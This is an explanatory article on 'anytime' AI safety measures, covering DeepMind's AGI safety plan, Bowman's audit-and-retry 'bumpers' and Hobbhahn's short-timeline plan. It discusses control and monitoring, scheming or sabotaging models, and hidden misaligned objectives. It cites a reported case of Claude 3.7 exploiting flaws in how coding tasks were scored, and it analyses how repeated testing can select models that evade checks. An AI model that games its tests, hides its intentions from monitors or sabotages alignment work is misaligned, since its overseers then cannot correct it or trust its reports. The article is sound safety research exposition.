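# Anytime safety measures: AI safeguards that can be put in place quickly on existing systems

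## What counts as a safety measure ready at any time

An anytime safety measure is a safeguard that an AI developer could put in place quickly, whenever needed, on its existing training and serving systems. Suspending a user's account is one example. A mathematical theory of how goal-seeking machines behave doesn't qualify, however much it might eventually improve safety, because it may need many more years of work. The term comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks.

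They wanted an approach that a developer could "put into place at any point", because nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive. They take seriously the possibility of short timelines, in which some AI system matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, before 2030. They therefore separate mitigations that a developer can apply whenever the need arises from foundational research that could take many years to produce results but might make AI much safer. Their examples of this slower work are agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. They think this work is worth funding but leave it out of their plan.

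The plan covers two kinds of harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes with an AI system against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help attacking a power grid. Misalignment is an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's announcement of the plan, gives the example of an AI system asked to book cinema tickets that hacks the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" loosely, since they also count a bias that training has left in the system like an instinct, and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide.

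"Anytime" has an older use in computing. Dean and Boddy (1988) coined "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* for a procedure that gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one the longer it runs. In the safety sense, the word describes a safeguard that is ready at any moment, rather than a computation that can be interrupted at any moment.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, uses the related phrase "anytime preparedness". It means running quick and slow projects in parallel, so that the best results so far are available whenever danger comes. In the quick project, researchers would adapt an existing model into a guardrail; in the slow one, they would train a new kind of model from scratch. "Anytime" here describes the whole research programme,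 including the slow work, whereas Shah and colleagues use it as a test that rules out slow work when choosing which measures to work on.

### The pipeline, and what a change costs at each stage

How quickly a developer can apply a safety measure depends largely on where it acts in the pipeline, the sequence of stages that produces and runs a model. Each stage builds on the one before, so a developer who changes one stage generally has to redo only the later ones.

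In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects and cleans an enormous body of text and other data and trains a model on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. If the developer later decides that the model should not have been trained on certain documents about dangerous biology, it can easily remove them from the data, but the weights already reflect them, so it has to train new weights from the beginning. It must then repeat the later training and the safety tests, and refit any safeguard that reads the old model's internal activity, because the new model has different internals.

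Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. At this stage the model learns to refuse harmful requests, and many models also learn to produce a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer or action. To change behaviour through post-training, the developer trains its stored weights on new examples and tests the model again, without repeating pretraining. The tests have to cover more than the behaviour in question, because training that fixes one fault can introduce another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as only moderately demanding in computing power but very demanding in labour, with developers alternating between training and testing until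 they are satisfied with the results.

The serving stack is the software and hardware that run the finished model for users, and it contains most of the filters. A typical filter is a classifier, a model that scores text as allowed or harmful and can trigger a block. A linear probe is a classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards and uses very little compute. A developer worried about misalignment can also have a second model read the first one's actions and chain of thought. Engineers can change a filter without changing the main model's weights. They retrain the classifier or adjust the score at which it blocks, then check how many harmless requests the new version blocks.

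The last stage is controlling who may use which model, and for what. A developer can reserve a dangerous capability for customers it has vetted, or cut off an account that keeps setting off the monitors. Neither step involves training the model, though vetting customers takes staff and time.

Developers can change filters and access, the two fastest stages of the pipeline, only if they still run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they cannot recall such a model afterwards. Other people then run it on their own machines, outside any monitoring.

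### Three requirements inside the word "quick"

Saying that a developer could apply a measure quickly implies three things: the technique already works, it fits the current pipeline without redesign, and its lead time (the time from the decision to use it until it takes effect) is short. These conditions are easy to treat as one because some measures, such as suspending an account, meet all three, but many others meet only two.

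Unlearning is the attempt to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model. It could be added to post-training as one more step, which a developer might finish in days. But Shah and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet found a technique that works, and that unlearning may harm legitimate uses too much to be practical.

Limiting who inside a company can access the weights is difficult for a different reason. Computer security has long experience with access control, but researchers handle weights in their ordinary work. Shah and colleagues explain that the developer first needs interfaces through which its staff can continue that work, and only then can it harden those interfaces. This requires redesigning how the company builds models, which it is unlikely to finish in the week after an alarm.

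Filtering pretraining data fails only the lead-time requirement. Developers already curate their data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing examples of dangerous knowledge as one use of curation. Filtering therefore fits into the current pipeline. But it doesn't change a model that has already finished pretraining, so a developer that decides to filter today won't see the effect until its next model is ready.

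The DeepMind plan is clearest about fit, since it focuses on techniques a developer can integrate into current AI development. It also describes itself as a research agenda with many open problems, so some of what falls under its anytime heading does not work yet, or not well enough. Amplified oversight is the main example. It means using AI systems to help people judge outputs too difficult for them to judge unaided, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. If it worked reliably, the developer could use the resulting judgements in the kind of training it already does. Until then it is a research project, and a developer who needed it next month could not count on having it. On the strict reading, an anytime measure has to meet all three requirements.

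A measure that would otherwise take too long can qualify if the developer prepares it in advance. For example, a developer that had already pretrained a second model on filtered data and kept it in reserve could switch to it in days. Lead time starts at the decision to put the measure in place, so work finished earlier doesn't count. The same goes for a classifier that engineers have trained and tested but not yet turned on. Whether a technique is an anytime measure therefore depends partly on the developer and the date.

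### From the first sign to a working safeguard

Lead time is only part of how long a response takes. Somebody has to notice the problem and somebody has to decide what to do about it before any building starts. In full:

response time = noticing + deciding + building + rolling out

lead time = building + rolling out

Building covers making the measure and testing it; rolling out means getting it onto every machine and in front of every user it concerns.

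Dean and Boddy made a similar division for robots. They imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt partly hidden by a partition. Once an object comes into sight, the robot has until the object reaches the end of the belt to classify it and respond. They split the robot's time into prediction (working out what is coming and when), deliberation (choosing a response) and reaction (carrying it out), all of which must fit between the first sign of an event and the event itself. For much of their analysis they set reaction time to zero, as if the robot only had to press a button. Suspending an account takes almost no reaction time, while for a new pretraining run, reaction takes up nearly all the available time.

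An invented incident, with illustrative durations, shows how the parts add up. A developer sells access to a chat model. A few users find a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should refuse, and use it to plan break-ins to hospital computer systems. Five days later, an analyst reviewing flagged conversations discovers the misuse. The developer considers three remedies.

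| Illustrative days | Filter change | Fine-tune | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding | 0.5 | 1 | 14 |
| Building | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Rolling out | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Lead time | 1.5 | 13 | 107 |
| Response time | 7 | 19 | 126 |

To change the filter, engineers collect examples of the harmful requests and of innocent ones that resemble them, such as a hospital's security staff asking how to protect a server. They retrain the classifier, run it on a sample of ordinary traffic to see what it blocks by mistake, and deploy it to the serving machines. The model behind the filter doesn't change, so the jailbreak still works if a harmful request gets past the classifier.

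The fine-tune changes the model itself. Staff prepare several thousand examples of the requests with proper refusals, train the model on them, repeat the safety tests and replace the weights on every machine. Training may be the shortest step. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) studied small models on a single workstation with four graphics chips. One fine-tuning run on a model of about four billion weights took around an hour and a half, while generating all the data took three to five days for each size of model. A large developer has far more computing power but also far larger models, and people still have to check the examples.

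For the new pretraining run, the developer strips material on network intrusion from its data and starts again. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that an openly documented model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining, with two short follow-on stages, took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9, with each post-training stage run several times to compare settings. The total is for a settled recipe and leaves out substantial modifications and new research ideas, which they say could lengthen it a good deal. A developer removing a whole subject from its data for the first time would probably have some of that extra work to do. The developer would also take longer to decide on the run, because it would tie up computers meant for something else.

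In the table, the filter's lead time is about 70 times shorter than the pretraining run's, but its response time is only 18 times shorter, because both responses start with the same five days of noticing the problem. Even if the engineers could build the new filter instantly, the response would still take six days. Noticing the problem sooner would therefore save much of the response time for a filter change, but very little of it for a pretraining run. Noticing could also take much longer than five days. The analyst in this story could read what the users had asked for, but a misaligned model might produce work that looks good to anyone who checks it.

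Lead time also determines how late the developer can decide on a measure and still have it ready in time. If the developer expects serious harm on a certain day, it can decide on the filter change a day and a half before, but it must decide on the pretraining run 107 days before, when it will have much less evidence that the harm is coming.

In practice the developer would combine these measures, suspending the accounts at once, changing the filter, and starting the fine-tune the same week. According to the table, the new filter is working on day 7 and the retrained model on day 19. For the twelve days in between, anyone who opens a new account and gets a request past the filter will still receive help from the model.

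## Google DeepMind's case for measures that fit current systems

A developer deciding what safety research to fund has to weigh how reliable an approach would be against how soon it could be ready. The approaches that could be ready soonest tend to be ad hoc, with what Shah and colleagues call "rough edges". The DeepMind plan consists mostly of such approaches. Shah and colleagues defend that choice with an argument about evidence and five assumptions about how AI will develop.

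### The evidence dilemma

For most risks of a new technology, Google DeepMind favours a policy of "observe and mitigate". A company releases its product in stages, looks for harm through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws, and tightens safeguards where harm appears. Rules written earlier, before people understand the technology, can remove benefits without preventing much harm. Google DeepMind gives the example of airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

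This policy doesn't work for severe harm, which DeepMind defines as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A fatal crash of a self-driving car is too small to count, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts. DeepMind thinks society, rather than DeepMind itself, should draw the line somewhere in between. Nobody can wait for a harm of this size to happen and then learn from it. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

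However, researchers who act early have little evidence to guide them. If they prepare for a danger that no existing system poses, they may spend years on a safeguard that proves infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary, and a safeguard based on a wrong guess can do more harm than good. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

Google DeepMind's researchers decide what to prepare for now by asking whether they can already foresee how a dangerous capability would arise. They can for cyberattacks, since an AI model had already found at least one previously unknown vulnerability in real software by the time they wrote. They also prepare for AI agents, for systems whose concepts people cannot easily follow unaided, and for AI that does AI research in much the way human researchers do. They put off work on AI systems that edit their own weights, goals that drift as a system learns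 during use, and the new dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They expect that by the time those dangers become foreseeable, there will be better evidence on whether they are real and what a safeguard would have to handle.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations for the risks they keep, using tasks that stand in for the skills an attacker would need. Nobody can run these tests constantly, so developers set the alert threshold below the dangerous level, leaving a margin, measured in months or computing power, in which to prepare. Measures that can be put in place quickly need a smaller margin, so they ease the evidence dilemma but don't remove it.

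### Assuming that the pipeline stays and the date is unknown

A measure that fits today's pipeline is useful only if the dangerous system comes out of a similar pipeline. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the current paradigm will continue, with developers still using learning and search but with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. They cite a study which found that limits on electricity, chips, data and hardware speed need not prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Any rival approach would also start far behind, because the money, data centres and trained staff are already committed to this one.

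In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Daniel Filan asked Albanie, a DeepMind researcher who had worked mostly on the plan's assumptions, how much change the paradigm assumption allows. Albanie answered that abandoning the transformer, the network design behind current language models, would not violate it, but building AI by uploading human brains would. He called it one of the looser assumptions in the plan. Filan pointed out that a looser assumption is easier to believe but justifies fewer research directions. For example, a change of network design could force engineers to rebuild every linear probe even if the paradigm assumption remained true.

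The assumption could fail in two ways. If progress within the current paradigm stalls before AI becomes dangerous, DeepMind will have wasted some research, but the danger will also be further off. If a different paradigm takes over, many of the planned measures will no longer apply, and Shah and colleagues accept that they would have to rethink their approach from the start.

The urgency comes from a separate assumption, that timelines are uncertain. Shah and colleagues cite forecasts that vary widely and keep changing. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's would most likely arrive around 2052. Two years later she revised this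 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. A review of 95 older predictions found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. From this evidence, Shah and colleagues conclude only that short timelines are plausible.

Is "plausible" enough to justify putting quick measures first? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow research project would prevent 90% of the expected harm but won't finish until 2030, while a quick measure would prevent 40% whenever AGI arrives. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, then:

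slow project prevents 0.9 × (1 − *p*)

quick measure prevents 0.4

The quick measure does better only if *p* is above about 56%, so a developer who could fund just one of the two would have reason to choose it only if they thought short timelines were more likely than not. Cotra's 15% is well below that, though she was forecasting a slightly different milestone.

But a large developer can fund both. Without a quick measure, it would have nothing to use if AGI came early, so even a modest chance of short timelines is a good reason to prepare one. This seems to be the best reading of the argument, since Shah and colleagues say it is important that developers *have* an anytime approach in case timelines are short. The argument doesn't settle how much of the budget should go to it. If the assumption were false and everyone knew that AGI was thirty years away, most of the reason for preferring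 quick measures would disappear. Albanie made the converse point to Filan, saying that some of DeepMind's current projects make little sense in the fastest scenarios, but the company keeps them because it doesn't know which scenario it is in.

In *Import AI 407*, Jack Clark compared DeepMind's date with that of Anthropic, the rival developer he co-founded. Anthropic thought very powerful systems could arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027. On that timetable, research that takes many years would be even less useful to a developer.

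### Assuming that AI will pass human ability

Shah and colleagues see no reason for AI to stop improving once it matches the best people. Chess programs kept improving past that point. The strongest one they cite had a rating of 3643 in 2024, compared with a human record of 2882, which gives it an expected score of nearly 99% against a player with the record rating.

This "no human ceiling" assumption rules out what would otherwise be the easiest anytime measure, having a person check the work, because reviewers cannot reliably judge outputs that are beyond them. The plan therefore relies on amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people judge difficult outputs. Its goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on them. No current technique achieves that, so DeepMind depends on a method that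 doesn't work yet, even though uncertain timelines favour methods that already do.

If AI leveled off at the ability of human experts, people could check far more of its work by hand. Amplified oversight would still have some use, because AI could produce work much faster than people could read it.

### Assuming that progress may accelerate without jumping

The remaining two assumptions concern the speed of progress. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, that the resulting systems will be better at it, and that progress will feed on itself. They express the idea with a growth model from economics:

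(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *I*^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *I* is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the return on extra effort, while β gives the rate at which new improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*, then better software means proportionally more research effort, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this into the equation gives:

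d*A*/d*t* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If λ equals β, the exponent on *A* is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is larger than β, *A* grows faster than any exponential and, in the model, becomes infinite at a finite date. In practice, some limit outside the model would slow growth before then.

So the question is whether the ratio λ/β is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where economists estimated it at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to exclude a true value of 1 or slightly more. Estimates for other areas, such as computer vision, are mostly above 1, but the data are too poor for statistical significance. The model also leaves out the computing power that research experiments need, which makes it too optimistic about growth, and it holds the stock of computing power fixed, which makes it too pessimistic. This evidence supports no more than Shah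 and colleagues claim, which is that runaway growth is plausible.

Acceleration would shorten the calendar time between one dangerous capability and the next, which strengthens the case for measures that developers can put in place quickly. Without it, they would have more time to respond, and measures that take a year to build would be more attractive.

Approximate continuity limits how bad this could get. It is the assumption that general AI capability does not jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Shah and colleagues do not claim that capability will grow gradually over calendar time, since research effort might itself grow explosively. They can tolerate surprises that are moderate in size, rare, and confined to a narrow skill.

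This assumption allows DeepMind to use measures that would not work against an arbitrarily capable system. If the next model is only somewhat stronger than the present one, engineers can test a safeguard on the present model, find its flaws and fix them in time. If continuity is false, a successful test is weak evidence that the safeguard will work on the next model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if progress were completely unpredictable, no developer could feasibly provide adequate protection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, argues that continuity is not a safe assumption. Losing it would probably damage the plan more than losing any of the other four assumptions, because the plan depends on learning from systems that are not yet dangerous enough to cause severe harm.

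The two assumptions about speed are in tension even if both are true. Filan asked Albanie to imagine that each doubling of research effort requires new safeguards. At first the effort doubles every three days, and DeepMind's staff can barely keep up. Then it doubles every day and a half. Progress is still continuous relative to research effort, but no human team can devise safeguards that quickly.

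Albanie agreed that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work, and called this "a fairly foundational component" of the plan when things move quickly. He also thought developers might well be unable to show that such a scheme was safe, in which case progress would have to stop. Some people at other laboratories put automating safety research at the centre of their plans. Google DeepMind's plan doesn't mainly aim for this, but would move towards it as progress sped up.

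Stopping is attractive as a fallback because a developer can halt its own training run almost at once. But Shah and colleagues warn elsewhere in the plan that one developer's restraint may accomplish little if a careless rival races ahead, and they leave the governance needed to prevent that outside the plan's scope. In the fastest scenario, the plan may therefore depend on cooperation between companies or governments, which nobody can arrange at short notice.

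### The measures DeepMind selected

The table lists the main measures, with the state of each as Shah and colleagues described it in April 2025.

| Measure | What the developer does | State in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Against misuse** | | |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Standard practice; complete resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible |
| Capability suppression | Tries to make the model unable to help with a dangerous task | Partial suppression works; full removal remains elusive |
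| Monitoring | Uses probes, classifiers and human reviewers to detect misuse | In use, but a young field |
| Access restrictions | Vets users and their purposes | Well established in banking, new in AI |
| Security of weights | Limits and watches access to the weights | Ordinary access control is mature; encryption throughout training needs large changes |
| Societal readiness | Uses AI to strengthen outside defences, such as by patching power-grid software | Needs partners outside the company |
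| **Against misalignment** | | |
| Amplified oversight | Uses AI to help people judge AI outputs | Open problem; may work for moderately superhuman AI but not for superintelligence |
| Robust training | Seeks out situations where the model behaves badly and trains on them | Developers cannot yet show that they have covered enough situations |
| Control | Monitors and restricts the model as if it were an untrusted employee | Borrows from computer security; a misaligned monitor might stay silent |
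| Interpretability | Studies the model's internal workings | Nascent; not yet able to verify alignment |

None of the measures against misuse is strong enough alone. Shah and colleagues note that researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in a decade on making image classifiers resist inputs designed to fool them, and largely failed to solve the problem. They see no reason to count on refusal training doing better, so they combine it with monitoring and access restrictions. Clark compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a thick enough stack blocks most attacks. He found little in the plan surprising and thought the other leading developers were doing much the same.

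Layering safeguards helps only if they fail in different cases. Shah and colleagues think that the failures of different monitoring techniques are "somewhat decorrelated", so one technique will often catch what another misses. But they also report that researchers had not yet measured the benefit of combining them. A developer that added a third filter in an emergency could fairly safely assume that it helped, but would not know how much.

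DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. DeepMind first tries to train a model that pursues the goals its developer intended, using amplified oversight and robust training. In case that fails, it also limits which tools the model can use, records what the model does, and has monitors that need little compute pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. Google DeepMind's announcement of the plan adds that when a monitor's assessment of an action's safety is uncertain, it should block the action or flag it for review. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that the company has since developed this second line in a 35-page road map that treats AI agents as potential rogue insiders.

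The second line is much closer to being an anytime measure, because a developer can build it from known security methods without first learning how to align a model. But it achieves less. If AI systems are to take over safety research, each generation has to help align the next, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping. An aligned model would try its best to help, but a misaligned model under guard might sabotage the work, and people would find the sabotage hard to spot because the research would be new to them. Control might therefore prevent a catastrophe this year and still leave nobody able to align next year's model. Under rapid acceleration, the plan needs AI help with alignment more than anything else.

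### How far the selection follows the rule

Several of the selected measures would not meet a strict standard of readiness. Shah and colleagues include unlearning, for example, because even partial success would be useful. A method that only made a capability hard to restore would still reduce the risk from models whose weights stay with the developer.

Interpretability is harder to justify as a measure for current systems. Shah and colleagues hope that it will one day expose a misaligned model that behaves well only to pass its tests, and they call for "basic science" to get there. When Filan asked why DeepMind didn't give up on a field that had yet to produce a safety-critical application, Albanie gave several reasons. The field may have received only a small share of the effort that goes into AI, so its limits are unknown, and the benefits would be very large if it worked. DeepMind lets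 its researchers' views of what is promising shape its choices. Albanie also pointed out that models have grown by many orders of magnitude, and that a science can change when its objects change scale, as biology did with better microscopes. These are reasonable grounds for a long-term bet, but they don't show that interpretability could be used at short notice.

The plan leaves out agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods, which are also long-term bets. The readiness of the techniques can't explain why the plan includes interpretability but not the science of deep learning, since both are basic research into how trained networks work.

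Most areas are on the list because a developer could add the results to its existing pipeline if the research succeeded. An interpretability tool, for example, could examine a model already in service. A better theory of goal-directed agents has no obvious place in the pipeline and might imply building something else entirely. Shah and colleagues also say they prefer areas with some empirical support and areas that seem necessary for reducing risk. Amplified oversight is probably on the list as a necessity, since without it nobody could supervise a system more capable than its overseers. The science of deep learning is a borderline case by any of these criteria.

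DeepMind uses "anytime" mainly as a rule for choosing research. A developer that had to act tomorrow could use only part of the plan: refusal training, monitoring, access restrictions, ordinary security for the model's weights, and basic controls on what the model itself may do.

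## The case for catching and correcting misalignment by trial and error

A developer that has prepared every quick measure in DeepMind's plan still has to decide what to do when one of them detects a misaligned model. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Samuel Bowman, an alignment researcher at the company, proposes finding out roughly what went wrong in training, going back to before it happened, and trying again. His bumpers, named after the barriers that keep beginners' bowling balls out of the gutters, are audits and monitors that catch a misaligned model before it does irreversible harm. He thinks developers of early AGI should prioritize building these bumpers over working out a theory of alignment. The opinions are his own, but he says the idea has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

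### The seven steps

1. The developer starts with a pretrained base model.
2. It fine-tunes the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, using people's preferences, preferences that another model generates, and rewards for good results.
3. At several points during fine-tuning, it runs alignment audits, using many methods in parallel.
4. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, staff try to identify the cause quickly and approximately.
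5. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and make another attempt, using what they have learned.
6. They repeat this until the model appears, as best they can tell, to be well aligned. If their attempts keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.
7. The developer rolls the model out, inside the company and to customers, but keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears, staff return to step 4.

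According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Marks and colleagues introduced the alignment audit in 2025 as a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden misaligned objectives. An auditor might examine the model's internal representations or prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.

The search for a cause in step 4 has to go deep enough that the fix doesn't merely hide the first symptom, but it needn't produce a complete explanation. Staff can read the training logs, test saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or trace the behaviour back to particular training data. In an easy case, they might only have to redesign a reward that the model had learned to exploit, or remove a batch of badly labelled examples. In a real case described by Bowman, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic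 model, showed that the model was exploiting flaws in how coding tasks were scored. Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning and reduced the problem, but the released model still took related shortcuts.

Each retry repeats only fine-tuning, unless the cause of the misalignment lay in the pretraining data. But Bowman warns that a retry might still mean discarding large parts of an expensive fine-tuning run.

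### Detection without a theory

Bowman expects the loop to reach a model with no remaining warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts. He also expects that such a model would very likely be aligned, though he isn't certain of either claim.

The hypothesis rests on the claim that detecting misalignment is tractable. If an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably expose the misalignment before the harm occurs, though perhaps only after release. In the short term, researchers are unlikely to understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed. Bowman also thinks that existing training methods can plausibly fail, which is why bumpers are needed, but that they can work at least under ideal circumstances, which allows the loop to end.

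Bowman argues that detection should be easier than theory because a misaligned model would have to evade every method at once. It could never show any hint of its intentions in its internal representations or written reasoning, even while testers manipulated its inputs and internal states. It would have to distinguish real opportunities for harm from the many that testers had staged. And it would have to do all this without being much more capable than the people spot-checking its work. No single method is reliable enough, but he expects about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, to be sufficient.

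He also points out that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially all of the naturally occurring misalignment Anthropic had seen up to 2025. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a developer has no record of the cases nobody noticed.

Bowman admits that his strategy "largely gives up on" highly confident, principled arguments for safety. He expects developers' understanding of alignment to resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering. He defends the strategy because he thinks building and testing bumpers would usually get developers to any level of confidence they could plausibly reach soon more quickly than developing a deeper science of alignment would. He leaves open how much confidence a developer should have before releasing a model.

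To test the bumpers, Bowman suggests giving a team of researchers full knowledge of the checks and asking them to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes every check. If the team succeeds, the checks are inadequate. If the team fails, the developer has only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

### Hobbhahn's plan for a developer in a hurry

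Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, starts from a stricter limit in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow his plan, but won't accept more than three months' delay. He assumes no major breakthroughs in alignment research, no major international treaties, and no change in the basic kind of model, so the company has to rely on somewhat better versions of its existing tools.

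Hobbhahn works backwards from two conditions he considers the minimum for avoiding catastrophe. The weights must be secure by the time an AI system can replace a top researcher. And the first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully, which means secretly working against its developer without anyone detecting or stopping it. If both conditions hold, the company can use that system to prepare for more capable ones. Bowman also aims to hand that work over to AI.

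Hobbhahn's plan depends heavily on the chain of thought. He wants developers to keep it readable and faithful to the model's actual reasons, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and raises the cost of high-stakes uses fivefold. While it stays that way, their main defence is close monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and the backup is control, which means restricting the model on the assumption that it is scheming. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, control becomes the main defence. He gives interpretability and amplified oversight lower priority because, with so little time, waiting to solve the fundamentals "is too risky of a bet".

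Both plans cover how to respond to warning signs as well as having measures ready. A company could have a full set of monitors and still not know what to do when one went off. Bowman gives a procedure for responding, including a point at which to give up on the current approach. Hobbhahn asks developers to decide beforehand which evidence of scheming would lead them to do nothing, retrain the model or discard it, and he wants company leaders to agree on what would make them pause development.

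Hobbhahn's plan also includes work that does not qualify as an anytime measure, such as security measures that may take years to develop. He admits an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning.

### When a model finally passes

The main objection to trial and error is that repeated testing selects for models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. Bowman raises it himself. How serious it is depends on two quantities. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model, and *s* the chance that a misaligned model passes all the checks. Suppose that aligned models always pass. Then a fraction *qs* of attempts are misaligned and pass, a fraction 1 − *q* are aligned and pass, and:

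chance that a passing model is misaligned = *qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs six checks, each of which misses 30% of misaligned models. If the checks fail independently, a misaligned model passes all six with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. If they are fully correlated, they all miss the same models, so *s* is 0.3, the same as with one check.

| Chance that a passing model is misaligned (illustrative) | Independent checks, *s* = 0.0007 | Fully correlated checks, *s* = 0.3 |
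|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 0.07% | 23% |
| *q* = 0.95 | 1.4% | 85% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so if every attempt is a fresh draw with the same *q* and *s*, a model that passes on the twentieth attempt is no more likely to be misaligned than one that passes on the first. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with an example. A developer has a list of training ideas, of which 90% produce a misaligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, and the test is easy to circumvent, the chance is probably still about 10%, because training has taught misaligned models to pass and *s* is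 close to 1.

Bowman's loop falls between these cases. The developer uses the audit's findings to decide what to change, but doesn't train the model directly on the audit. If the change removes the cause of the misalignment, *q* falls. If it removes only the symptom the audit detected, the model is as misaligned as before and that audit no longer catches it. If three of the six independent checks become useless in this way, *s* rises from 0.0007 to 0.027. With *q* at 0.95, the chance that a passing model is misaligned then rises from 1.4% to 34%.

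Repeated failures are also evidence that *q*, the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model, is high. A developer doesn't know beforehand how hard alignment is, and attempts by the same staff with similar methods are likely to succeed or fail together. A developer that starts out thinking *q* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.95 should be about 96% sure, after five failures in a row, that it is 0.95. If the sixth model then passes fully correlated checks, it has an 81% chance of being misaligned, compared with 44% for a model that passed at the first attempt. With independent checks, the figures are 1.0% and 0.2%. So a long run of failures should make the developer more suspicious of a model that finally passes, even if no fix has weakened the checks, but good checks keep the danger small.

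Hobbhahn's three-month time limit leaves room for seven retries after the first attempt, assuming the illustrative lead time of 13 days for a fine-tune and no time spent finding each cause. When *q* is 0.95 and the checks are independent, the chance that any of the eight models passes is about one in three. With fully correlated checks it is 96%, but most of the models that pass are misaligned. A developer with poor checks would therefore be more likely to finish on time, and could easily take this as a sign that the loop had worked.

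*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that developers shouldn't always keep their tests out of training. Training on a test makes it less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models, and the final odds depend on both effects. In the example with 90% misaligned models, suppose that training on the test made it useless as a check. The developer would still do as well as if it had kept the test out of training, provided the training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. That is a large improvement to expect from training on a test that models can easily circumvent. The paper's other suggestion, which is more useful for Bowman's loop, is to use a trusted test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, and drop them.

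Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent versions of all his bumpers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening them, while one with only two or three could get unlucky after a handful of attempts. He says nobody can be highly confident of this, and suggests adding new checks late in the process if it takes many attempts. He also lists findings that should make a developer distrust the checks, such as a model misbehaving in a staged test while tools that read its internals detect no problem.

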